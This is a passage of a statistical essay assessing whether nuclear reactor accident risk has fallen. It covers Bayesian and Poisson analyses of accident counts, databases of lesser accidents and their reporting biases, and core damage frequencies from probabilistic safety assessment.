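A p-value is used to pass or fail the evidence, and evidence from only three accidents was always likely to fail. The p-value also does not give the probability that the rate fell. A Bayesian comparison can make better use of weak evidence because it measures how many times more likely the record is under one hypothesis than under another. This ratio is called the Bayes factor.

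The rate before the Convention, if it had continued, would have led to about three major accidents since. If the rate had halved, the expected number would be 1.5. The Poisson formula then gives the probability of exactly one accident:

- No change: 3 × e⁻³ = 0.149
- Halved: 1.5 × e^(−1.5) = 0.335

The single accident therefore favours a halving of the rate over no change by about 2.2 to 1, which is modest evidence. Someone who thought both equally likely in 1996 should now put the probability of a halving at 69 per cent.

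With *n* accidents, the odds in favour of a halving are 4.5/2ⁿ. No accidents would have given odds of 4.5 to 1, and two would have given only 1.1 to 1. Three would have favoured no change by about 1.8 to 1, so counting the Fukushima reactors as three independent accidents reverses the direction of the evidence.

Larger effects are also compatible with the record. If the Convention had cut the rate tenfold, the expected number of accidents would be 0.3 and the probability of exactly one would be 0.22, which is higher than under no change. But if the rate had doubled, the expected number would be six, and exactly one accident would be about a tenth as likely as under no change.

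These odds are somewhat too high, because they treat the earlier rate as known when it is estimated from only two accidents. Averaging over the plausible values of that rate lowers the odds in favour of a halving from 2.2:1 to about 1.5:1. If the earlier rate leaves out Chernobyl, because that accident prompted the Convention, it would predict about 1.6 accidents since 1996. The one accident in that period would then favour a halving by only 1.1:1.

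### The years without an accident since 2011

No major accident has happened since March 2011, in about 6,110 reactor-years up to January 2026. The highest accident rate reasonably consistent with this record is a more useful figure than the simple estimate of zero, which nobody believes.

If the true accident rate is λ per reactor-year, the probability of no accidents in *T* reactor-years is e^(−λ*T*). This falls to 5 per cent when λ*T* is about 3. When no accidents have occurred, the 95 per cent upper limit on the rate is therefore about 3/*T*, which statisticians call the rule of three. For 6,110 reactor-years without an accident, the limit is 4.9 accidents per 10,000 reactor-years.

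That limit is more than twice the rate over the whole period up to and including Fukushima, which was 2.1 per 10,000. At that earlier rate, there would have been a 28 per cent chance of no accident in the years since. The quiet period is good news, but it could plausibly have happened without any fall in the rate.

Even if there are no more major accidents and the fleet stays the same size, the limit will not fall to today's long-run average of 1.46 per 10,000 until about 2060, or to 1 per 10,000 until about 2083.

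### Models that let the rate change

Splitting the record into two periods is a crude way to look for a trend. Escobar Rangel and Lévêque (2012), in *How did Fukushima-Daiichi core meltdown change the probability of nuclear accidents?*, instead fitted four models to the yearly number of core melts. They looked beyond the three major accidents to ten core melts from 1959 to 2011, including partial melts and accidents at experimental reactors, and counted Fukushima as one.

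| Model | Rate before Fukushima, per 10,000 reactor-years | Rate after | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Constant rate | 6.2 | 6.7 | 8% |
| Constant rate, combined with an engineering estimate | 4.1 | 4.4 | 8% |
| Steady trend over time | 0.10 | 0.32 | 230% |
| Recent years given more weight | 0.44 | 19.5 | 4,300% |

Before the accident, the highest of these estimates was more than 60 times the lowest. The differences come mainly from the models' different assumptions about how the past relates to the present.

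#### The falling trend

In the third model, the rate fell by about 11 per cent a year, a highly significant result. The before-and-after test is also significant, with a p-value of about 0.001, when it includes all ten core melts, nine of which happened before the Convention. So counts can show that the rate of core melts fell, if they include small and early ones.

Most of the fall came before plant review missions, the conventions and almost everything else in the regime except the earliest IAEA standards. Five of the ten core melts had happened by the end of 1969, when reactors had run for only about 420 reactor-years. The other five happened over the roughly 20,100 reactor-years since. The fall also came as the industry moved on from experimental designs. If only the core melts since 1970 are counted, four came before the Convention and one after, and the p-value is 0.07. Leaving out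 Chernobyl as well raises it to 0.16.

Escobar Rangel and Lévêque write that their trend would reflect the combined effect of stricter regulation, better technology and investment in safety. A trend over time cannot show how much each contributed, let alone distinguish the effect of international regulation from that of national regulation.

#### How fast to discount the past

The fourth model has the long name of Poisson exponentially weighted moving average. It gradually discounts old accidents and old reactor-years, on the grounds that a melt in 1966 says less about today's reactors than a melt last year. In outline, the model keeps two running totals, *a* for accidents and *b* for reactor-years. Every year it multiplies both by a weight ω (omega) and then adds the new data:

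*a* (this year) = ω × *a* (last year) + new accidents

*b* (this year) = ω × *b* (last year) + new reactor-years

The estimated rate is *a*/*b*. If ω is 1, nothing is discounted and the model assumes a constant rate. Escobar Rangel and Lévêque estimated ω at 0.814, with a standard error of 0.035. At that value, an accident loses half its weight in a little over three years. By 2010 the most recent core melt on the list, at Greifswald in 1989, had about 1 per cent of its original weight, so the estimated rate was very low when Fukushima was added at full weight.

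The paper's abstract describes a tenfold increase in risk, but its results table shows the rate rising from 0.44 to 19.5 per 10,000, a factor of 44. In the abstract of the journal version, *How Fukushima Dai-ichi core meltdown changed the probability of nuclear accidents*, Escobar Rangel and Lévêque (2014) give no multiple and write only that this model gives a greater increase than the classic models.

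The size of the jump depends heavily on ω. The table below applies the same discounting to the ten core melts, assuming for simplicity that the number of reactors stays constant.

| Weight kept each year (ω) | Time for an accident to lose half its weight | Rate after Fukushima, as a multiple of the rate before |
|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 13.5 years | 1.6 |
| 0.90 | 6.6 years | 4 |
| 0.865 | 4.8 years | 10 |
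| 0.814 | 3.4 years | 41 |

Values of ω within two standard errors of the published estimate give multiples from about 6 to more than 300. The estimate also depends on which accidents are counted. When Escobar Rangel and Lévêque used a broader list of nuclear accidents, their estimate of ω dropped to 0.684, which discounts the past even faster. They expected that counting only the accidents that released large amounts of radioactive material would give little sign that the past should be discounted at all.

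They defend the large jump as realistic. In their view, Fukushima revealed that other plants were probably also in hazardous places under weak regulators, so one accident could reasonably offset decades of apparent progress. This argument has some merit, since an accident can reveal a problem that many plants share, but the model contains no information about sites or regulators. With ω at 0.814, it relies on the equivalent of about five years of data, and a period that short usually has no major accidents and occasionally has one. Its estimate will therefore be very low in most years and jump after any accident. With no core melt from 2012 to the end of 2026, the same discounting would reduce the 2011 estimate by a factor of about 20, even if no plant had improved.

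### What the counts can exclude

Accident counts are much better at ruling out extreme rates than at detecting moderate changes. Bizet and Lévêque cite engineering assessments that put the chance of a major accident at about one in a million per reactor-year. For a fleet of 400 reactors, that would mean one accident every 2,500 years. If that had been the average rate across all reactors so far, the probability of three or more major accidents would be about 1 in 700,000, so the world's reactors as a group have clearly not been that safe.

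A fleet's average accident rate does not refute a very low estimate for a particular new design. Bizet and Lévêque use one core damage accident per million reactor-years as the most optimistic value for the EPR, a recent French design. Accident counts alone could show that a design is this safe only after three million reactor-years without an accident, or about 7,200 years of operation by today's entire fleet.

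A rate of one in 10,000 remains plausible. *Exploring the limits of safety analysis in complex technological systems* (2012) took this as the most conservative calculated rate for core damage and noted that it would typically have led to only about one accident by then. But at that rate, the chance of three or more accidents was about 18 per cent by March 2011 and 34 per cent by January 2026.

The record can also exclude a drastic rise in the accident rate. If reactors since October 1996 had averaged one major accident per 1,000 reactor-years, there would have been about 12 by now, and the chance of at most one would be about 1 in 20,000.

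## What larger collections of lesser accidents show

Power reactors have had too few major accidents to reveal a trend, so several analysts have tried to measure safety with lists of lesser accidents, such as fires, leaks and equipment failures, which are much more common. *Reassessing the safety of nuclear power* (Wheatley, Sovacool and Sornette, 2016) defends this approach by analogy with earthquakes. Seismologists would have missed the law that links an earthquake's size to its frequency if they had looked only at the few largest earthquakes.

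A longer list gives a test more statistical power, but a fall in lesser accidents is evidence about major ones only if two conditions hold. The list must include about the same share of accidents from every period, or a change in reporting will look like a change in safety. The lesser accidents must also share causes with the major ones, since a fall in steam leaks, for example, would be little evidence about the danger from a tsunami.

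### A list based on cost

In *Of Disasters and Dragon Kings* (2015), Wheatley, Sovacool and Sornette defined an accident as an unintentional event at a nuclear energy facility that killed at least one person or did at least $50,000 of property damage. They searched for sentences containing both a term such as "nuclear power" and a term such as "leak" or "explosion", and kept an event only if a published source confirmed it. The sources ranged from journal articles and regulatory filings to press releases and newspaper stories in English. The list covers the whole fuel cycle, including mines, enrichment plants and reprocessing sites.

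Each event's cost, estimated in 2013 dollars, is the sum of property damage, emergency response, clean-up, evacuation, lost output, fines and legal claims, plus $6 million for each death. The 2015 version had 174 events, and the 2016 version had 216, of which 104 cost at least $20 million.

The trend analysis uses only events that cost more than $20 million. Hofert and Wüthrich (2013), in *Statistical Review of Nuclear Power Accidents*, chose this threshold for an earlier version of the list, which had 102 events, because the reporting of events below it seemed rather arbitrary. More than half of those smaller events happened in the United States. In a typical one, a maintenance worker fell through an unmarked manhole.

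### The fall around 1986

Wheatley and colleagues divided the number of costly events in each year by the number of reactors operating, and fitted a Poisson model in which the rate changes by a fixed percentage a year:

rate in year *t* = e^(β₀ + β₁ × (*t* − 1970))

The estimate of β₁ for 1970 to 2014 was −0.049, with a standard error of 0.010. That is a fall of nearly 5 per cent a year, far too large to explain by chance. Two separate curves, with a break at Chernobyl in April 1986, fitted the data better than one.

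| Point on the fitted curves | Costly events per 1,000 reactor-years |
|---|---|
| 1970 | 14.4 |
| 1986, end of the first curve | 9.8 |
| 1986, start of the second curve | 4.1 |
| 2014 | 2.7 |

Neither curve has a significant slope on its own, so most of the clear change is the drop at the break, where the rate fell by a factor of about 2.4. For the years after the break, Wheatley and colleagues recommended a rate of 0.002 to 0.003 events per reactor-year. The journal version, *Of Disasters and Dragon Kings* (Wheatley, Sovacool and Sornette, 2017), gives a rate of about 0.003, or just over one costly event a year worldwide.

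This is much better statistical evidence of a fall than three major accidents could provide. It also largely avoids the problem of reforms that follow accidents, because Chernobyl is only one event among about a hundred. But the break probably looks sharper than it was, because the analysts chose its date after seeing the data.

The size of the trend also depends on the version of the list. Hofert and Wüthrich had 61 events above the threshold and estimated a statistically insignificant fall of 1.4 per cent a year since 1970 (standard error 1.1). They found no fall when they used only the years after 1988. The 2015 version has about 40 additional costly events and gives an estimated decline more than three times as steep, so the additions presumably came disproportionately from the early years.

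The drop coincides with the 1986 conventions on notification and assistance, but those apply only after an accident and could hardly have prevented a $20 million equipment failure. More plausible causes include the IAEA's first plant review missions, the control-room simulators and new emergency procedures that US operators were introducing in response to Three Mile Island, and the Soviet Union's modifications to its remaining Chernobyl-type reactors. The reactor-building boom was also ending, so there were fewer new plants with early faults. A single worldwide accident rate cannot separate the effects of these changes.

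The Convention on Nuclear Safety is a more likely cause of safer operation, but the list shows no comparable drop when it took effect in 1996. This is weak evidence against the Convention, because the slope after Chernobyl is so uncertain (−0.015, with a standard error of 0.02). The rate could have fallen by almost 80 per cent or doubled between 1986 and 2014.

### Heavy tails and dragon kings

The cost of events changed at a different time from their frequency. Among events above $20 million, the median cost fell from $283 million before 1980 to $77 million afterwards. A standard test gave a p-value of 0.015 for the difference between the two sets. Wheatley and colleagues suggest that the industry reacted to Three Mile Island by improving its safety standards and reporting more small events. More reporting of small events would lower the median even without any improvement in safety.

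The mix of sites may also explain part of the change. Seven of the 15 costliest events in the 2015 version happened at the Sellafield complex in England, the Rocky Flats weapons plant in Colorado or the Kyshtym waste store in the Soviet Union, all of them before 1972.

After 1980 the costs follow a Pareto distribution, a formula for quantities in which very large values are rare but not negligible. With *x* in millions of dollars, the share of costly events that exceed *x* is

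P(cost > *x*) = (*x* / 20)^(−0.55)

About 12 per cent of events above the threshold should therefore cost more than $1 billion, 3 per cent more than $10 billion, and 1 per cent more than $100 billion. Events ten times as costly are only about 3.5 times rarer, so larger events contribute more to the total cost. Statisticians call this a heavy tail. If damage had no upper limit, the average cost would be infinite, and Hofert and Wüthrich concluded that no finite premium could pay for unlimited insurance.

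One or two events therefore account for most of the total loss. Fukushima caused nearly 60 per cent of all damage in the 2015 version, and Chernobyl and Fukushima together caused 84 per cent in the 2016 version.

If the Pareto formula is right and no accident can cost more than Fukushima's $166 billion, events below $1 billion make up 88 per cent of the count but only about 8 per cent of the expected loss. A regime that prevented all of them would greatly reduce the count but barely reduce the expected damage. The count would hardly change if the regime instead halved the risk of another Fukushima.

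Wheatley and colleagues go further and argue that the largest accidents are "dragon kings", Sornette's term for events too large to fit the distribution of smaller ones. The poor fit suggests that a different mechanism produced them. In a reactor, one failure might set off others until nobody can control the accident. The main evidence comes from ranking accidents on a logarithmic scale of radiation released. Of 15 events above 3.5 on this scale, 11 fit a smooth curve, while Chernobyl, Fukushima, Three Mile Island and Kyshtym form a cluster between 7 and 8. A model with a separate group for the largest events fitted significantly better (p = 0.04). *Multiple Outlier Detection in Samples with Exponential & Pareto Tails* (2015) reached the same conclusion but noted that the shape of the data weakened its tests.

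This evidence is weak. Three Mile Island ranks above Fukushima on the radiation scale, although the damage estimate for Fukushima in the same list is 60 times as large. For cost, the p-value is about 0.1, and one of the three supposed dragon kings is the 1995 accident at Tsuruga in Japan, a sodium leak at the Monju prototype reactor that damaged no fuel but led to a very long shutdown.

The 2016 paper suggests that past reforms may have made extreme accidents more common while reducing moderate ones. The three costliest events all happened after 1980, but so did 59 of the 103 events above the threshold in the 2015 version. If cost were unrelated to date, there would be about an 18 per cent chance that all three fell after 1980. It seems more likely that the reforms reduced ordinary failures and that nobody yet knows how they affected extreme ones.

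### Two tests for learning

Rose and Sweeting asked whether accidents became rarer as operators gained experience, which they measured by cumulative reactor-years, *N*. In their basic model, the expected number of accidents per reactor-year is

*e*(*N*) = α × e^(−β*N*)

where α is the initial rate and β is the speed of learning. If β is zero, operators learned nothing that reduced accidents. Rose and Sweeting fitted the model separately to two lists, one from the *Guardian* newspaper and an earlier one of Sovacool's. For the longer Sovacool list they added a second term, so that learning could be faster in the early years.

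| | *Guardian* list | Sovacool list |
|---|---|---|
| Events | 16 | 99 |
| Criterion | INES level 2 or above | a death, or more than $50,000 of damage |
| Speed of learning, β (× 10⁻⁵) | 1.58 | 5.36 |
| Standard error (× 10⁻⁵) | 5.5 | 2.48 |
| p-value for no learning | 0.78 | 0.029 |
| Estimated rate per reactor-year | 0.0012 falling to 0.0009 | 0.010 in 1963, 0.004 in 2010 |

The *Guardian* list shows no detectable learning. If the analysis starts in 1958, after the first accident on the list, the estimated accident rate rises over time, though the rise is not significant. In Sovacool's list, the accident rate fell by a factor of 2.5 while cumulative experience grew more than 150-fold. At that pace, the rate halves every 13,000 reactor-years, or about every 31 years with today's fleet.

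These results conflict less than they seem to. The *Guardian* estimate is compatible with anything from a sixfold fall to a nearly fourfold rise, which easily includes the estimate from Sovacool's list. If operators had learned at the rate estimated from Sovacool's list, a test using the *Guardian* list would have had only about a one-in-six chance of detecting it.

The lists also record different things. INES ratings measure radiological harm and damage to safety systems, while Sovacool's list includes any expensive failure, even if it brought the reactor no closer to an accident.

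### Whose accidents are on the lists

The United States accounts for 54 of the 99 events on Sovacool's list, but only 3,731 of the 14,766 reactor-years up to the end of 2011, or about a quarter. The chapter's table by country adds up to 94 events, probably because Rose and Sweeting excluded five that had nothing to do with power generation. Based on those 94 events, the United States had 14.5 accidents per 1,000 reactor-years and the rest of the world had 3.6. Rose and Sweeting could not tell whether American reactors had more accidents or American accidents were more likely to become public.

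The paper reports no sign that any country other than the United States differed from the rest, but its own table shows that India did. India had 7 events in 357 reactor-years, compared with 1.3 expected at the average rate outside the United States. At that rate, the chance of seven or more events would be about 1 in 2,500. English-language newspaper coverage might explain the high counts for both India and the United States, except that Britain and Canada had fewer events than expected.

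Raising the threshold to $20 million does not remove the imbalance. In the 2015 version, North America had 7.4 costly events per 1,000 reactor-years from 1980 to 2014, compared with 2.5 in Western Europe.

An international archive of INES ratings would help, but the IAEA only encourages states to share events at level 2 and above, and it removes them from its public website after 12 months. Laka, a research group in Amsterdam, has republished the IAEA's reports going back to 1990, but it adds no events of its own, so anything that states did not report is still missing. Sovacool's lists are fullest for North America, where only 20 per cent of events in the 2015 version had a rating, compared with 74 per cent in Western Europe.

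Most minor events are missing from all of these lists. French operators alone report about 12,000 events a year and class 600 to 800 of them as significant for safety, according to Wheatley and colleagues. Rose and Sweeting also suspected large gaps, because the accident rate from the *Guardian* list is only about four times their estimated rate of core melts, and lesser accidents should outnumber core melts by far more.

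### How better reporting can hide a real fall

Wheatley and colleagues call their estimates conservative because missing events make the accident rate look too low. This is a fair defence of their estimated rate, but the estimated trend can be wrong in either direction because the share of events that are missing may rise or fall over time.

Suppose reactors ran for 5,000 reactor-years in each of two periods, and the true accident rate halved from the first to the second while reporting improved.

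| | Earlier period | Later period |
|---|---|---|
| Accidents that happened | 100 | 50 |
| Share that reached the list | 40% | 80% |
| Accidents on the list | 40 | 40 |

An analyst with only the list would conclude that nothing had changed. With ten times as many reactors, the list would show 400 accidents in each period, and the analyst would be more confident in the wrong conclusion. If the share of accidents reported had instead fallen from 80 to 40 per cent, the list would show half as many accidents in the second period even if the true rate had stayed the same.

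Something like the first case probably affects the *Guardian* list. The part that Rose and Sweeting analysed has one accident in 1957 and then none for 19 years, although fuel melted at several reactors in that time. Missing early accidents would make it harder to detect any later learning. Secrecy had a similar effect in the Soviet Union. In 1975 a fuel channel failed at Leningrad 1, a reactor of the same type as Chernobyl's, and released radiation for a month, but nobody warned the surrounding region.

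The opposite bias is also possible. Hofert and Wüthrich noticed an unusually high number of reported American events after Three Mile Island, which they thought might be an overreaction to the accident. Those extra reports would raise the rate just before Chernobyl and exaggerate the drop that followed. But this bias could explain the whole drop only if the share of costly events that reached the list fell by more than half after 1986, just as Soviet authorities were becoming more open. A real fall in costly events is the better explanation, although its size is doubtful.

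### What the dollar figures measure

An event's cost depends on what the regulator does next. *Open Comprehensive Nuclear Events Database* (Wheatley, Kröger and colleagues, 2018) gives examples. The Cook plant in Michigan shut down for three years from 1997 over concerns about its containment design. The shutdown cost $3.6 billion to $5 billion, though the event rated only level 1 on the INES scale. In 1982, pressure pipes ruptured at Chernobyl's Unit 1 and contaminated the building. That event rated level 5, but the reactor probably restarted ten days later, and the estimated cost is only $10 million to $100 million.

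A strict regulator can therefore lengthen a list of events selected by cost, because it may order long shutdowns for faults that a lax regulator would ignore. If the international regime made regulators stricter, the number of costly events could rise even as plants became safer.

The estimates have also changed greatly between versions. Hakner (2016), in *Risk of another Chernobyl or Fukushima type accident plausible, experts say*, published the revised costs of the 15 most expensive events.

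| Event | 2015 estimate, $ billion | 2016 estimate, $ billion | 2018 estimate, $ billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fukushima Daiichi, 2011 | 166 | 166 | 244–415 |
| Chernobyl 4, 1986 | 32 | 259 | 213–356 |
| Three Mile Island, 1979 | 2.8 | 11 | 110–225 |
| Chernobyl 1, 1982 | – | 1.1 | 0.01–0.1 |

The estimated cost of Three Mile Island rose sharply, mostly because it now includes $100 billion to $200 billion of safety improvements that other plants made afterwards. Wheatley and colleagues concede that analysts could reasonably leave these out because they were beneficial. The distribution of costs is still heavy-tailed after the revisions, since the three major accidents account for about 80 per cent of all costs in the 2018 database. An event's rank, or whether it passes a threshold, is much less certain.

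### Replies and later revisions

NEI Nuclear Notes (2011), the blog of the American nuclear industry's trade association, was early to dispute Sovacool's work, accusing him of ignoring the industry's strong safety record. Rose and Sweeting, by contrast, saw their results as support for the sociologist Charles Perrow's "normal accidents" theory, which implies that nobody can run reactors indefinitely without major accidents. They added that a more detailed analysis would need more openness from the IAEA.

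By 2018 Wheatley and Sornette, two of the original analysts of the Sovacool database, had joined new colleagues in describing it as much lower in quality than their replacement. The new database had about 870 civil events, official sources for more than 90 per cent of all entries, and INES ratings alongside costs. They also called it misleading to count accidents at experimental and weapons facilities among commercial core damage accidents. The geographical imbalance remained despite the better sources, as North America still had 55 per cent of the events relevant to core damage, with 29 per cent of the reactor-years.

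The group has since expanded this work into *The ETH Zurich Curated Nuclear Events Database*, which has 1,250 events and concentrates on how close each came to a serious accident. *Comprehensive Empirical Assessment of Nuclear Power Risks*, a 2022 working paper based on such events, again reports a Pareto distribution with a separate group of dragon kings. It attributes 95 per cent of the risk to causes outside the system. If that is right, lists made up mostly of internal equipment faults and operating errors are a poor guide to the accidents that matter most, even if reporting is complete.

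## Whether falling calculated risk shows real improvement

Major accidents are rare and lists of lesser ones are uneven, so regulators and operators usually judge a reactor's safety by calculation, using probabilistic safety assessment (PSA), which American sources call probabilistic risk assessment. Analysts break an accident down into failures common enough to measure, such as a pump not starting, and calculate how often those failures would coincide. The main result is the core damage frequency (CDF), the expected number of core damage accidents per reactor-year. Calculated CDFs for American reactors have fallen greatly since the early 1990s. The actual risk has also fallen, but by much less than the largest published reductions in CDF.

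### How the calculation works

A PSA starts with an initiating event, a disturbance that ends normal operation. Analysts list the systems that should respond and draw an event tree, which branches at each system according to whether it works. Each path through the tree is called a sequence, and some sequences end in core damage. Analysts use a second diagram, the fault tree, to calculate each system's failure probability from those of its parts. The failure rates of parts come largely from operating experience, which is plentiful because plants have thousands of similar pumps and valves.

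In the example below, a plant loses outside power 0.05 times a year, an illustrative rate from Siu and colleagues. The other numbers are invented:

- Each of two diesel generators fails with probability 0.02, so both fail with probability 0.02 × 0.02 = 0.0004.
- If both fail, a pump driven by the reactor's own steam can cool the core for some hours. It fails with probability 0.05.
- If the steam pump works, operators have to restore power before its batteries run out. They fail with probability 0.1.
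- If at least one generator works, electric pumps cool the core. They all fail with probability 0.00002.

| Sequence ending in core damage | Calculation | Per million reactor-years |
|---|---|---|
| A generator works, but all electric pumps fail | 0.05 × 0.9996 × 0.00002 | 1.0 |
| Both generators and the steam pump fail | 0.05 × 0.0004 × 0.05 | 1.0 |
| Both generators fail, the steam pump works, power returns too late | 0.05 × 0.0004 × 0.95 × 0.1 | 1.9 |
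| Total | | 3.9 |

A full PSA does this for thousands of sequences, with initiating events ranging from broken pipes to earthquakes, and adds up the results. Some studies also calculate how much radioactive material would escape and whom it would harm.

### When one cause disables every backup

Multiplying 0.02 by 0.02 assumes that one generator's failure does not make the other's more likely. But the two may share a fuel supply, a maintenance crew or a basement that can flood. When several backups fail for one shared reason, engineers call it a common-cause failure.

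Suppose that 5 per cent of generator failures have a cause that disables both machines. The probability that both fail is then

0.05 × 0.02 + (0.95 × 0.02)² = 0.00136

This is more than three times the earlier figure, and it raises the tree's total from 3.9 to 10.9 per million reactor-years. Adding generators of the same kind would not help much. Four independent generators would all fail with probability 0.00000016, but if the shared cause disables all four, the probability cannot drop below 0.001, about 6,000 times higher.

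Raju (2014), in *Estimating the frequency of nuclear accidents*, describes an early calculation that wrongly treated failures as independent. In 1966 General Electric put the chance of a catastrophic failure at one in a million per year, because three major subsystems would each fail only once in a hundred years. Raju applies the same reasoning to the 13 backup generators at Fukushima Daiichi, 12 of which the tsunami disabled at once. If each generator had a 10 per cent chance of failing in a given year, independently of the rest, the chance of exactly 12 failing would be about 1 in 100 billion.

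Modern PSAs include common-cause failures, so these examples do not describe current practice. The difficulty now is estimating how likely these failures are. Operating experience is sufficient to show how often a maintenance error affects two generators, but far too limited to show how often a very large tsunami will reach a particular site.

### The fall in the American figures

American plant operators completed the first full round of these studies by the mid-1990s. According to Siu and colleagues, the results implied about one core damage accident every 100 years for a fleet of 100 reactors. Later submissions, mostly from 2008 onwards, implied about one every 200 years. That is an average of about 50 accidents per million reactor-years, with individual plants ranging from 4 to 100. Siu and colleagues attribute the fall to changes in both the plants and the models.

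The industry's trade association, the Nuclear Energy Institute (NEI), reports much larger falls. NEI's *The Nexus Between Safety and Operational Performance in the U.S. Nuclear Industry* (2020) gives a tenfold drop in the average CDF since the early 1990s. An NEI presentation, *The Evolving Role of Risk-informed Decisionmaking in Nuclear Safety* (True, 2024), gives a twentyfold drop since 1992.

The two figures probably differ mainly because they cover different events. True's figure covers only internal events, mainly equipment failures and operating errors, while the twofold fall also includes fires, floods and earthquakes. In the presentation *Perspective on Safety Improvements for Commercial Nuclear Power Plants*, Thaggard, a research director at the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission, also cautions that the large reduction is limited to internal events and that external hazards can add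 significantly to the risk. Thaggard's staff looked at 51 measures of safety and found no trend in 32. They also judged the improvements since 2000 to be smaller than those of the 1990s.

NEI made a useful attempt to separate the effect of better plants on calculated risk from the effect of better models. It took the Commission's models of six common plant types, which Idaho National Laboratory builds as an independent check on operators' studies. It ran each model twice, once with recent data on equipment and initiating events and once with data from before the 1990s reforms.

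| Plant type | CDF with older data, per million reactor-years | CDF with recent data | Fall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Westinghouse, four cooling loops | 98 | 14.5 | 6.8 times |
| Babcock & Wilcox | 75 | 21 | 3.5 times |
| Combustion Engineering | 66 | 13 | 5.1 times |
| General Electric BWR 4 | 12.7 | 4.7 | 2.7 times |
| General Electric BWR 5 | 12.6 | 4.0 | 3.1 times |
| General Electric BWR 6 | 45.5 | 10.0 | 4.6 times |

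Calculated risk falls by a factor of 4.3 on average. Less frequent initiating events account for a factor of about 3 and more reliable equipment for about 2, while slightly more time out of service for maintenance raises the risk. If the 4.3 factor holds for the whole fleet, new hardware, new procedures and changes in the models together account for the remaining factor of about 2.3 in a tenfold fall.

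Even the factor of 4.3 may overstate the improvement. Siu and colleagues note that early PSAs relied on expert judgment for the frequency of initiating events, and that later statistics showed those estimates to be too high. Any such estimates in the older data would make the plants of that time look riskier than they were. But unplanned reactor shutdowns, a common kind of initiating event, are easy to count, and NEI reports that they have fallen by a factor of six since the late 1980s. That decline alone should have lowered calculated risk.

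Even if American plants did become safer, that would be poor evidence that the international regime worked. NEI credits the plants' operators, the industry's peer-review body and the national regulator. Thaggard points to domestic rules, such as the 1988 requirement that plants be able to cope with a total loss of alternating-current power.

### Why two totals are hard to compare

The 1975 American estimate of one core melt per 20,000 reactor-years also works out at one every 200 years for 100 reactors. Siu and colleagues call this agreement with recent totals largely a coincidence. The 1975 study did not put numbers on fires, floods or earthquakes, so the three sets of results do not show that American reactors became twice as dangerous by the mid-1990s and then recovered.

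The scope of risk studies has kept growing since then. After a fire at the Browns Ferry plant in Alabama in 1975, analysts developed detailed fire models. Around 1990 a French study found that the risk during shutdown could be about as high as the risk at full power, so including shutdown would roughly double the calculated total. Dang, Roewekamp and Bareith (2026), in *OECD/NEA Working Group on Risk Assessment (WGRISK)*, report that many countries extended their studies after Fukushima to combinations of external hazards and to whole sites with several reactors. Each extension can raise the calculated risk of an unchanged plant or hide the effect of safety improvements.

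The uncertainty in each total is also large compared with the trend. In full-scope American studies from the 1980s, the upper end of the 90 per cent range was typically at least about ten times the lower end. Those ranges cover uncertainty in the inputs, such as failure rates, but usually not the possibility that the model is wrong. Suppose analysts study one plant twice, each time with a tenfold range and independent errors, and the second estimate is half the first. There would still be about a one in four chance that the true frequency had not fallen. Averaging over many plants reduces random errors, but not errors that all the models share.

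Revisions to the models also tend to lower the CDF, even when the plant has not changed. Analysts usually begin with pessimistic assumptions, find the accident sequences that contribute most, and then study those more realistically, which is a sensible use of limited time. Operators also have a reason to want lower estimates, because most of the recent American ones come from requests to change licence conditions, for example to keep equipment out of service for longer, and a lower figure makes approval easier. The regulator reviews these requests, so operators cannot simply choose a number, but studies prepared to win permissions are still an awkward basis for a history of safety.

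PSAs also assume that a plant complies with its safety rules, as both NEI and Bizet and Lévêque point out. This matters particularly for judging the regime because much of the international effort aims to make regulators more independent and operators more likely to comply. If that effort succeeded, the improvement would show up in a PSA only indirectly, for instance through better equipment reliability. A country with a weak regulator could report the same CDF as a country with a strong one.

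### Japan's very low figures

Comparisons between countries show how much calculated risk depends on the modelling. *Why Are Japanese Nuclear Power Plants “So Safe”?* (Narukawa, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) compares calculated CDFs for 11 Japanese pressurised water reactors with those for 26 American reactors of the same generation. The comparison covers internal events at full power and excludes flooding inside the plant where possible. The Japanese average was 2.5 per million reactor-years and the American average 24. The individual American values listed in the paper average nearer 18, so the gap may be sevenfold rather than ninefold.

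Narukawa and colleagues do not believe that Japanese reactors are that much safer. Japanese analysts use lower failure rates for several important components, in some cases by a factor of ten. Some Japanese plants reduce the chance of operator error by switching automatically to recirculated cooling water in an emergency, but some American plants do too. No single factor explains the gap. Narukawa and colleagues conclude that a low core damage frequency reflects the model's data and assumptions and does not directly measure safety.

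For many of the Japanese reactors, the latest CDFs are higher than those calculated in 2004, even though operators have added a good deal of safety equipment since Fukushima, including a separate emergency facility that by itself roughly halves the calculated frequency. The earlier studies were probably too optimistic, so the rise in CDF does not show that the post-Fukushima reforms made the plants more dangerous.

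International surveys cover targets more than results. *Safety Goals and Risk Metrics in Probabilistic Safety Assessment* (Gordon, Dang and Roewekamp, 2026) lists an objective of at most 100 core damage accidents per million reactor-years for existing plants in South Korea, and as a general objective in Japan and the United States. France and South Korea set 10 per million for new plants. A plant may meet such a target because it is safe or because its model underestimates risk, and the lists do not show how calculated risk has changed in each country.

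### The difference a single change makes

PSA is more reliable when analysts run one model twice, before and after a specific change to a plant. Siu and colleagues explain that the difference between the two results, called ΔCDF, is less sensitive to many uncertainties than either result alone, because the runs differ only in the part of the model that changed.

To see why, suppose the plant in the earlier event tree adds a third generator that has a different design, is in a different building, and has a failure probability of 0.05. The table shows the effect of this change under the original assumptions and under three possible errors.

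| Case | CDF before, per million reactor-years | CDF after | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model is right | 10.9 | 1.5 | 9.4 |
| The model omits earthquakes worth 30 per million, which the generator does not affect | 40.9 | 31.5 | 9.4 |
| Outside power really fails twice as often | 21.7 | 3.0 | 18.7 |
| The new generator shares the old ones' common cause | 10.9 | 8.4 | 2.5 |

Omitting earthquakes makes the calculated core damage frequency badly wrong both before and after a plant change, but it does not affect the difference between the two (ΔCDF). An error in how often outside power fails changes the size of the reduction but not its direction or the percentage by which risk falls. An error about the new equipment itself is more serious. A ΔCDF is therefore only as accurate as the analysis of what changed, which is a much smaller task than analyzing the whole plant correctly.

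Regulators already rely on such differences. US regulators treat an increase of up to one per million reactor-years as small when an operator asks to change its licence. Hungary allows no increase from changes to a plant. Interpreting these differences still requires care about the baseline. NEI reports that plants moving to new American fire rules cut their combined risk by roughly half, but the official comparison is with a hypothetical version of each plant that complies fully with the old rules.

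This method could help measure the regime's effect if a treaty review or a foreign mission led to a specific modification, as some did at Soviet-designed reactors. The ΔCDF would estimate how much the modification reduced the core damage frequency. Other evidence would have to show that the plant would not have made the modification without the review or mission.

### Raju's test of the vendors' figures

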